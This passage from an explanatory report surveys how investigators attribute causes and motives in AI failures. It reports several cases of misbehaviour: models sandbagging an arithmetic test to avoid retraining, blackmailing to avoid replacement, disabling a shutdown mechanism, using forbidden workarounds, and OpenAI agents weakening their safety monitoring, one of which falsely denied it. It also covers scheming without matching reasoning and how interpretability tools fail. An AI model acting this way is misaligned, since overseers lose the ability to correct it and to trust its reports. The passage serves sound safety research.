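Replay also shows why many failures have no single root cause. Suppose the office assistant normally has a check that blocks messages to unknown addresses, and somebody had switched it off before the incident. The investigator tests all four combinations:

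| Suspect document | Address check | Runs in which the list leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | On | 0% |
| Present | On | 0% |
| Absent | Off | 4% |
| Present | Off | 36% |

If we start from the incident and change one thing at a time, removing the document prevents 32 of the 36 points of harm, and restoring the check prevents all 36. The two effects add up to 68 points, almost twice the total harm. Neither factor is the sole cause, because most of the harm occurs only when the document is present and the check is missing.

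Shah divides such effects using the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a joint result. It introduces the causes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. The document adds nothing if it comes first and 32 points if it comes second, so its share is 16. The missing check adds 4 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The shares now add up to 36. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, Shah's software gave the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the true total of 0.91. Shah has not yet shown that the software does as well on real agents, where nobody knows the true answer.

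The shares are still a matter of convention. The check's share is 20 of 36 points, but this does not make it 56% to blame in any moral or legal sense, and restoring it would prevent all the harm even though its share is only partial. Testing every combination can also be impractical, since ten possible causes have 1,024 combinations and running each one 50 times would take more than 51,000 replays. Shah's software therefore tests only a sample.

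Duplicate causes produce the opposite error. If the retrieval store holds two copies of the malicious document and either is enough to mislead the assistant, removing one copy does not prevent the failure. An investigator who tests the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that combined in the live systems running its Claude models. None of them would have been visible as a wrong step in a transcript. Users began to complain about poor answers in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent.

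The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The software tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people had persistent trouble while others had none.

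On August 25, a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused the second fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, but a workaround for another problem had been hiding this. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Its engineers later traced that problem to two parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently and so gave different results for which token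 was most probable. In late August 2025 they deployed a correction and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary, and this exposed the fault in the shortcut. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes that it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The postmortem gives the share of requests affected only for the first fault. That share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. As far as Anthropic knows, the second and third faults did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms.

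Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and had released them to small groups of servers first. The tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still reach the right answer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The tests could have detected little at the start. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers, it can lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a 500-question test where a model usually scores 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points. A test run on servers without the fault would not have detected it.

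Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults had different symptoms on different models and platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a harmless-looking change made to its servers that day.

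The engineers had to separate the faults before they could explain the complaints:

- **Misdirected requests.** They corrected the rule for choosing servers and began releasing the fix on September 4. The postmortem does not describe the test that exposed this fault, though it credits users' detailed reports and patterns across different kinds of use with helping to isolate the problems.
- **Corrupted output.** Foreign characters in English answers were a distinctive symptom. The engineers identified the faulty configuration and reversed it on September 2, then added a test for unexpected characters to the release process.
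- **Dropped tokens.** The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. They eventually wrote a short program that reproduced it on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors, which pointed to the software that translates code for the chip. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

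The short program, a counterfactual test in which only the hardware and its software changed, is the strongest causal evidence in the account. The evidence for the other models is weaker. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on user reports that were consistent with the fault, and reversed the change on September 12. That evening, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes.

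The term "root cause" fits only loosely here, because two of the changes did damage only through faults that already existed. The change of August 29 depended on the earlier routing error, and removing the workaround depended on the hidden fault in the shortcut. The engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 even after an extensive investigation, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution, so nobody has established whether the fault ever affected that model. Any later improvement would be hard to attribute to the reversal, because fixes for the other two faults reached Sonnet 4 users in the same weeks.

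## Did the model mean to do it, or was it a mistake?

When an agent does something that looks deliberate, an investigator has to ask what it was trying to do, a question Anthropic's engineers didn't need to ask about Claude to repair the server faults of 2025. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was trying to make the program faster and misjudged what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

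*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a similar example to introduce model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. The post calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it went against the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, so neither label requires a model to think as a person does.

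Some cases fall between the two definitions. According to the post, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished tasks by risky methods that the user would not have endorsed, apparently because completing the task outweighed the risk. Such an agent may recognise the risk but not that the user would object. Clearer limits might be enough to prevent this behaviour, but an investigator would have to test that.

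### Reading first, then testing

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, applies the same protocol to six test environments in which models behave badly. Investigators first read many transcripts, including the chain of thought, and list possible explanations. Because the reasoning text may be misleading, they use it only to generate hypotheses. They use each hypothesis to predict what the model would do if its instructions or surroundings were different, then make that change and run the model again many times. Nobody knows the true motive, so they judge an explanation by whether experiments with different weaknesses agree on it.

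It is hard to remove a suspected cause completely without changing anything else. One cause can also mask the effect of another. In an earlier part of the project, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and came across a file showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a drop that could have been chance. But once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

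Failed predictions are especially hard to interpret because the model may lack the suspected motive or the test may not have worked. The researchers recommend concluding little from a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have detected the motive, for example because it had already done so in a known case.

### Kimi K2 Thinking takes a shortcut

The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, a small coding task. The model had to set up a type checker, which looks for a common kind of coding error, to run whenever somebody saved a change to a library's official history. It then had to save its own change, but the checker blocked this because the library already contained many type errors. The model could fix all the errors or use a workaround, which its instructions prohibited. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

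In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, so it might have been avoiding effort. It also sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's, so it might have honestly concluded that the errors should stay.

The workaround rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix, which is what we would expect if the model was avoiding effort. If the model had honestly thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

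The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, reasoning that a model hiding a workaround would prefer a narrow review that missed it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. The researchers conclude that the laziness is real but that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment.

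The second part is admittedly weak. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the review options, or known it had broken a rule but been unwilling to hide it. Sample size is also a limit, because only runs with a workaround count. At a rate of 13%, 100 runs would give about 13 such cases, and finding no cover-up in 13 cases is consistent with a true cover-up rate of up to about 21%.

The other evidence suggests, if anything, that the model knew. The instructions were in the context window, and the model never endorsed leaving the errors when it considered the matter separately. However, its answers outside a run may not reflect what guided it during one. In another of the project's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable clues and often cheated by opening the file that contained it. The model called this legitimate about 80% of the time when the researchers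 asked it afterwards about its own run, but never when they asked in the third person. It is hard to say which answer, if either, shows what the model "knew".

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which closer study of worrying behaviour turned up a less worrying explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow themselves to be shut down. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reanalysed the test and found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

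The second case comes from Anthropic's original blackmail tests, in which models facing deletion or replacement sometimes blackmailed a person to prevent it. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the post summarises, removed one instruction, which told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

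The shutdown result supports an innocent explanation better than the blackmail result does. Removing the instruction showed that it triggered blackmail, but not that the model failed to recognise blackmail as unwanted, and the trigger doesn't explain the 18% rate that remained without it. A company could easily write a similar instruction into a real system prompt. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests, though newer simulated deployments have revealed other concerning behaviours.

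The researchers chose the ten cases to show that innocent explanations are common, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of alarming behaviour is innocent. Even in the shutdown case, a clearer instruction might have overridden a weak preference for staying on rather than cleared up a misunderstanding. A dispute over OpenAI's model o3 centres on the same ambiguity.

### The dispute over o3

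The dispute is about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A model receives arithmetic questions and finds a documentation file. According to the file, if a model scores above 50%, its developers will not release it and will train it further to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then give wrong answers on purpose.

The model forensics researchers first studied DeepSeek R1, whose chain of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. They designed two sets of changes to make the user's intent clearer without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted a sentence saying that the test would show whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the file and marked the warning as for developers only. In the other, they moved the warning into a change log, with a note that it still applied but models were not supposed to see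 it. With these changes, sandbagging fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, disagreed that o3 was merely confused. In that study, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was losing points or updating a spreadsheet. The researcher argued that a model that was merely confused about its instructions should have failed those tests too. The researcher also argued that an investigator can make almost any misbehaviour disappear by changing the prompt enough, and that "the model was confused" will become a standard excuse.

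The forensics researchers soon withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, calling it badly worded, but they still doubted the earlier study's evidence. They pointed out that its prompts mentioned deployment, which could have made only the deployment warnings confusing. The critic then produced results from prompts without the sentence that mentioned deployment, with 200 runs per condition. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when a high score threatened deployment or its knowledge, but it did not sandbag significantly with any of them when the consequences were harmless. The forensics researchers accepted that this met their objection. They still denied having searched for an edit that worked, saying they had developed their changes on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment.

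On o3, the critic has the better argument. Confusion may explain some of the sandbagging, but it does not explain why the model reacted to some consequences and ignored others. The critic claimed only that a wish to avoid those consequences contributed, and the data do not show how much. For R1, the confusion explanation has not been ruled out, but nobody in the exchange had run the same comparison of consequences on it. An investigator who had stopped after the first set of tests would have concluded too early that o3 was only confused.

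Neither side could settle the question by reading o3's reasoning. The forensics researchers lacked its full chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that its results with Apollo depend on reading and trusting a model's reasoning. Even full access may not be enough. OpenAI reports that late in one model's training, the chain of thought contained such elaborate speculation about tests and grading that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

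### Explaining thousands of behaviours automatically

All these inquiries relied on people to read transcripts and design tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate much of this work with a system called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a fixed yes/no question for measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
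3. An agent forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures the change in the behaviour.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 was explaining animation code that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30. Removing the rest of the code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did still left the error in 73% of answers. The names `max` and `min` had evidently led the model to misstate the range.

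An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the target model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the pipeline on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data.

CHIVE has two important limits for incident work. It covers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers, so it would have missed Kimi's workarounds, which had a rate of 13%. It also shows which part of a prompt produces a behaviour, but not whether the model knew the behaviour was unwanted. Karvonen and colleagues treat the written explanations as possibly wrong or incomplete and rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

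### Why reading the model's internals did not help

Those measured effects can be used to test tools meant to show what is happening inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

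They repeated the test with two other models making the predictions. In the scores below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every edit that mattered received a higher probability than every edit that did not:

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
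| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already in the transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

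Sometimes a tool was actively misleading. Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped choosing "xqc" when the agent changed that default. But the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one.

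The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests, but those tests used models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that such narrow training leaves strong, easily readable traces in a model's activations. A tool can therefore find the quirk by looking for a concept that doesn't fit the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so the concepts involved don't stand out.

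This matters for developers' system cards. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a finding that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The finding is reassuring only if the model would have behaved properly had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that such claims are suggestive at best until tested experimentally. Their conclusion carries some weight because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its own system cards.

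The tools may still be useful despite the study's results. Most of the behaviours it tested were simple, and a plan to deceive might leave a clearer internal trace than a coding slip. The predictors could also only read activations, not alter them to see what happened. Still, an investigator should ask what a tool has revealed beyond what the transcript alone shows. Karvonen and colleagues note that most system-card case studies do not make that comparison.

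### Can investigators trust the chain of thought?

If the internals add little, the chain of thought becomes more important. The METR and Redwood team relied on it for nearly all their findings about the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack. But studies of reasoning models show that the chain of thought can misstate or omit the causes of a model's behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on the model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. In one prompt, a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 runs.

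Another user wanted an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 answers, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, it did not discuss how to portray him, so someone who read only the reasoning would not have noticed a decision being made. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model gave the peace-seeking portrayal in only three of 30 answers, so its knowledge of the real man had overridden the request. The researchers present these cases as examples and do not estimate how common such cases are.

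*SchemeArena* (2026) found similar gaps in stress tests that gave five agents goals that conflicted with their tasks. Some agents schemed, taking covert steps towards the conflicting goal, without any matching reasoning. Under pressure, agents also often reasoned about scheming but did not act on it. An investigator could therefore miss a motive by trusting a chain of thought that shows no scheming, or accuse a model based on a plan it never carried out.

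A misleading chain of thought may still supply the right hypothesis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the chain of thought essential for this, because investigators otherwise would not know which questions to ask. Karvonen and colleagues are less worried about forming hypotheses without it. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours, leaving out the causes, which other researchers had found with a natural-language autoencoder. The models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

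Four behaviours are a small sample, and some causes are stranger than these. In one of the post's ten cases, Anthropic investigated why Claude Opus 4.5 had invented search results after the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. The model had taken the planted claims for a prompt injection attack, which its training had taught it to ignore. Without the reasoning text, an investigator might have spent a long time testing for loyalty to Anthropic, because the behaviour looked like an attempt to protect the company.

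### Asking the model

Investigators can also ask a model why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer to an exam question. They picked cases in which removing the hint would have changed the model's answer. When asked to explain its answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint only 9% of the time. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, the model mentioned it about 1% of the time.

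After training on CHIVE results, models became much better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, but perhaps not because they can introspect. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the original model's behaviour just as well. Earlier researchers had found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower task using the same two models, so it is still unclear whether introspection helps. Training models to give full explanations worked less well, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they misled the more capable models that tried to use them.

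The wording of a question can also change the answer. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the investor email, it cited protecting investors every time and ethical concerns in 84% of cases. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced disclosure more than any other single change, from 65% to 35%. When the model had to rank its motives instead, human rights most often came first.

Self-reports are more informative about a model's general character than about its individual actions. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that were trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code and became harmful in other areas. The models rated themselves as more harmful after this training, and as less harmful again after corrective training. A summary of the work, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.90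 between the models' self-ratings, stated intentions and measured harmfulness. The researchers leave open whether the models were reporting on themselves or repeating a self-description that came with the harmful persona. Either way, a bad self-rating could prompt an investigation, though it wouldn't explain a particular action.

A good self-rating or a denial is much weaker evidence. A denial alone cannot clear the model, because training can teach it to deny a behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked directly.

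A false denial does not prove that a model meant to do something wrong. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

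The denial looks like the cover-up that the Kimi researchers searched for and did not find. But an agent might also give a false answer because the harness had already removed the relevant steps from its context window. An investigator would first need to find out what was in the window when the agent answered. If the steps were still there, the investigator would then ask the same question many times, with and without giving the agent a reason to conceal the action, and see whether false denials were more common when it had a reason.

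### Can an investigation establish a motive at all?

One objection is that several motives can produce the same action, so behaviour alone can't establish which motive an agent had. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) partly answers this with a formal definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The paper's example is a video-game agent that runs to the end of a level and picks up a coin there. If the agent still runs to the end when it is certain to get the coin regardless, it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stops running to the end once a coin is directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

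The definition assumes that the investigator and the agent represent the situation in the same way, and that the investigator can change enough of it to test for intent. Both assumptions are reasonable in a simple game but much less safe for a language model, which may treat the situation as a puzzle, a simulation or an attack. More tests can rule out more of these readings, but the o3 dispute showed that two groups can test the same model carefully and still disagree about which readings remain.

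There may also be no single motive to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that one part of a model's computation might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking's contradictory verdicts on its own cheating would be consistent with this. If so, the question of whether the model "really" knew may have no answer, and the definition of misalignment would not apply cleanly.

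An investigator can still establish the conditions under which the behaviour occurs, and that is often enough to choose a remedy without settling the model's motive. The researchers found, for example, that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to stop it, but that it mostly played fair against a human opponent. This approach is of little use for predicting behaviour in untested situations, where knowing a genuine motive would help most.

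The absence of a cover-up is the least reliable evidence for innocence, and it will probably become weaker as models improve. A capable model that meant to do harm would prefer actions it could pass off as mistakes, and it might not hide its tracks if it recognised the opportunity as a test. Investigators therefore need a way to report that they do not know. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) includes one in its method, which scores how strongly an agent's actions point towards an outcome. A high score counts as evidence of intention and a low score as evidence against it. If the score falls in between, or the agent had too little influence over the outcome, the investigator concludes that there is not enough evidence and generates similar scenarios to collect more.

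A developer may have to choose safeguards before it knows whether the model acted deliberately. If a repeat could do serious harm, it makes sense to choose safeguards that would work against deliberate action. These cost more than a simple filter, but they also protect against mistakes, whereas a filter designed for mistakes may do little to stop a model that is trying to get past it.

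## Can a behaviour be traced back to training?

Safeguards can contain a harmful tendency, but to remove it a developer usually has to find out what in training produced it. White-box access makes the biggest difference here, because a provider can use methods that are unavailable to a company using the model through the provider's service. The provider can rank its training examples by how much they probably contributed to a behaviour, compare the model with earlier saved versions (checkpoints), and review the records of its training runs. It can also change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away.

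Retraining a model with part of its training changed is a counterfactual test of whether that part caused a behaviour. Retraining is expensive, so developers often rely on cheaper evidence, much of which is only correlational.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. Doing this directly would take a full training run for every example. The estimate starts from the finished model instead:

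influence(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is the training example and *z*′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the average gradient over the training data changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the gradient for *z* into an estimate of how far the weights would shift without that example. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on *z*′ would have increased if *z* had been missing. A large positive score means *z* made the output more likely.

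The answer is approximate even in a simple case. Suppose the "model" is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. Removing the 6 lowers the average by 1, to 2, but the method estimates a fall of 0.75. With thousands of numbers, this error would almost disappear.

Influence functions have more serious problems when applied to language models. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 49 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used a compressed approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. Anthropic applied it to pretrained models and left fine-tuning, where many unwanted behaviours arise, for later work. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the Hessian of a modern network cannot normally be inverted, so practical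 methods have to alter it first. Removing one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group, as happened in the retrieval example when only one of two malicious documents was removed.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right examples. They trained small language models on a full collection of text, and again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for words such as "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%.

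Many of the other high-ranking sentences were indirectly relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two subjects, for example Paris but not France. Such sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but an investigator looking for the source of a false claim could easily blame the wrong document.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

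The best public example of tracing a behaviour that arose naturally involves OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also published its training data and checkpoints. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the model's preference training. Each training example contained a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. After this training, the version with 7 billion weights sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For example, one prompt asked for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The model complied in 95% of attempts, but never when the researchers removed the word limit.

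Xiao and Aranguri, who did the work with the interpretability company Goodfire, ranked the 378,341 training examples as follows:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that the model answered only after preference training, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. For each request, they ran the new harmful answer and the old refusal through the earlier checkpoint. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences, called the probe, is the direction in which the behaviour had changed.
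3. They did the same subtraction for every training example, using its accepted and rejected answers.
4. They ranked the examples by cosine similarity to the probe, which is 1 if two directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Most of the examples at the top paired a harmful request with an accepted answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. They entered the data without anyone planting them, because OLMo's developer had collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o score them, and used the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one.

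To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top examples, or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. With the original data, the model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time on 120 test prompts. The table compares the probe with a gradient-based method, which approximates influence, and with random selection:

| Change to the data | Probe | Gradient method | Random choice |
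|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 examples | 5.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Remove 12,000 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Remove 30,000 | 2.9% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Swap 3,000 | 6.4% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Swap 12,000 | 6.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Swap 30,000 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Removing the 30,000 examples that the probe ranked highest cut the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. Removing random examples had little effect, so this is strong evidence that the selected examples, as a group, helped cause the behaviour. It does not show that every selected example contributed, and something else must account for the remaining 2.9%.

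It is less clear which method works better. The gradient method did better than the probe at several sizes, but the results for random removal vary by about 1.5 points, so small differences may come from chance in training. Swapping 30,000 random examples also lowered the rate to 5.0%, so part of the benefit of swapping did not come from choosing the right examples. Swapping lowered scores on a mathematics test by about four points, whether or not the examples were chosen at random.

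Xiao and Aranguri also removed all the data from four of the 20 source models, which reduced the harmful rate to as low as 1.2%. This is weaker evidence against any particular set of four models, because the ranking methods produced different sets and removing any of them lowered the rate.

The method works best when the investigator already knows which behaviour to trace. The paper presents the behaviour as one that clustering found without anyone specifying what to look for. But Goodfire's web version, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, says that the researchers first noticed the behaviour in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and does not claim that clustering alone would have found it.

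*Concept Influence* reports the opposite test, training models on only the most influential examples instead of removing them. With a dataset of insecure code, training on the full data produced an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on the selected examples produced scores of around 10%. This shows that the selected examples can produce the behaviour, while removing them shows how much of it depended on them.

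### Comparing the model before and after

Developers can also study the effects of fine-tuning without looking at the data by comparing the model before and after, a technique called model diffing. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They converted this difference into words and added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect on the output. An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

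Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, needed only the probabilities that the two versions assign to each next token. While generating text, they adjusted these probabilities to favour whatever fine-tuning had made more likely:

log *p* ∝ (1 + β) log *p*(fine-tuned) − β log *p*(original)

Suppose fine-tuning raised one token from 0.5% to 5% and left another at 20%. With β = 1, the relative scores are 0.05² ÷ 0.005 = 0.5 and 0.2² ÷ 0.2 = 0.2, so the first token becomes the more likely choice. The method recovered specific false facts that researchers had trained into the models, such as drug names and vote counts, in 16 of 20 cases. It also kept producing a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The AI model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated topics.

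These results may not carry over to ordinary products, because each of these models was fine-tuned on documents that all share a narrow theme. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The researchers also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. An investigator who finds nothing with these tools therefore cannot conclude that fine-tuning changed nothing important.

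Comparing the two versions' answers directly may work about as well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to make this comparison. The method found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. But both it and the internal method it was tested against missed that one specially trained model treated its users as women, and instead reported side effects such as shorter answers. Even when model diffing succeeds, it shows what changed but not which part of the training caused the change.

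### Why GPT-4o became sycophantic

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and newer data. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One new part of the score came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main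 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to support their impression, so it released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

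The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn approval could do well on all of these because it was sycophantic.

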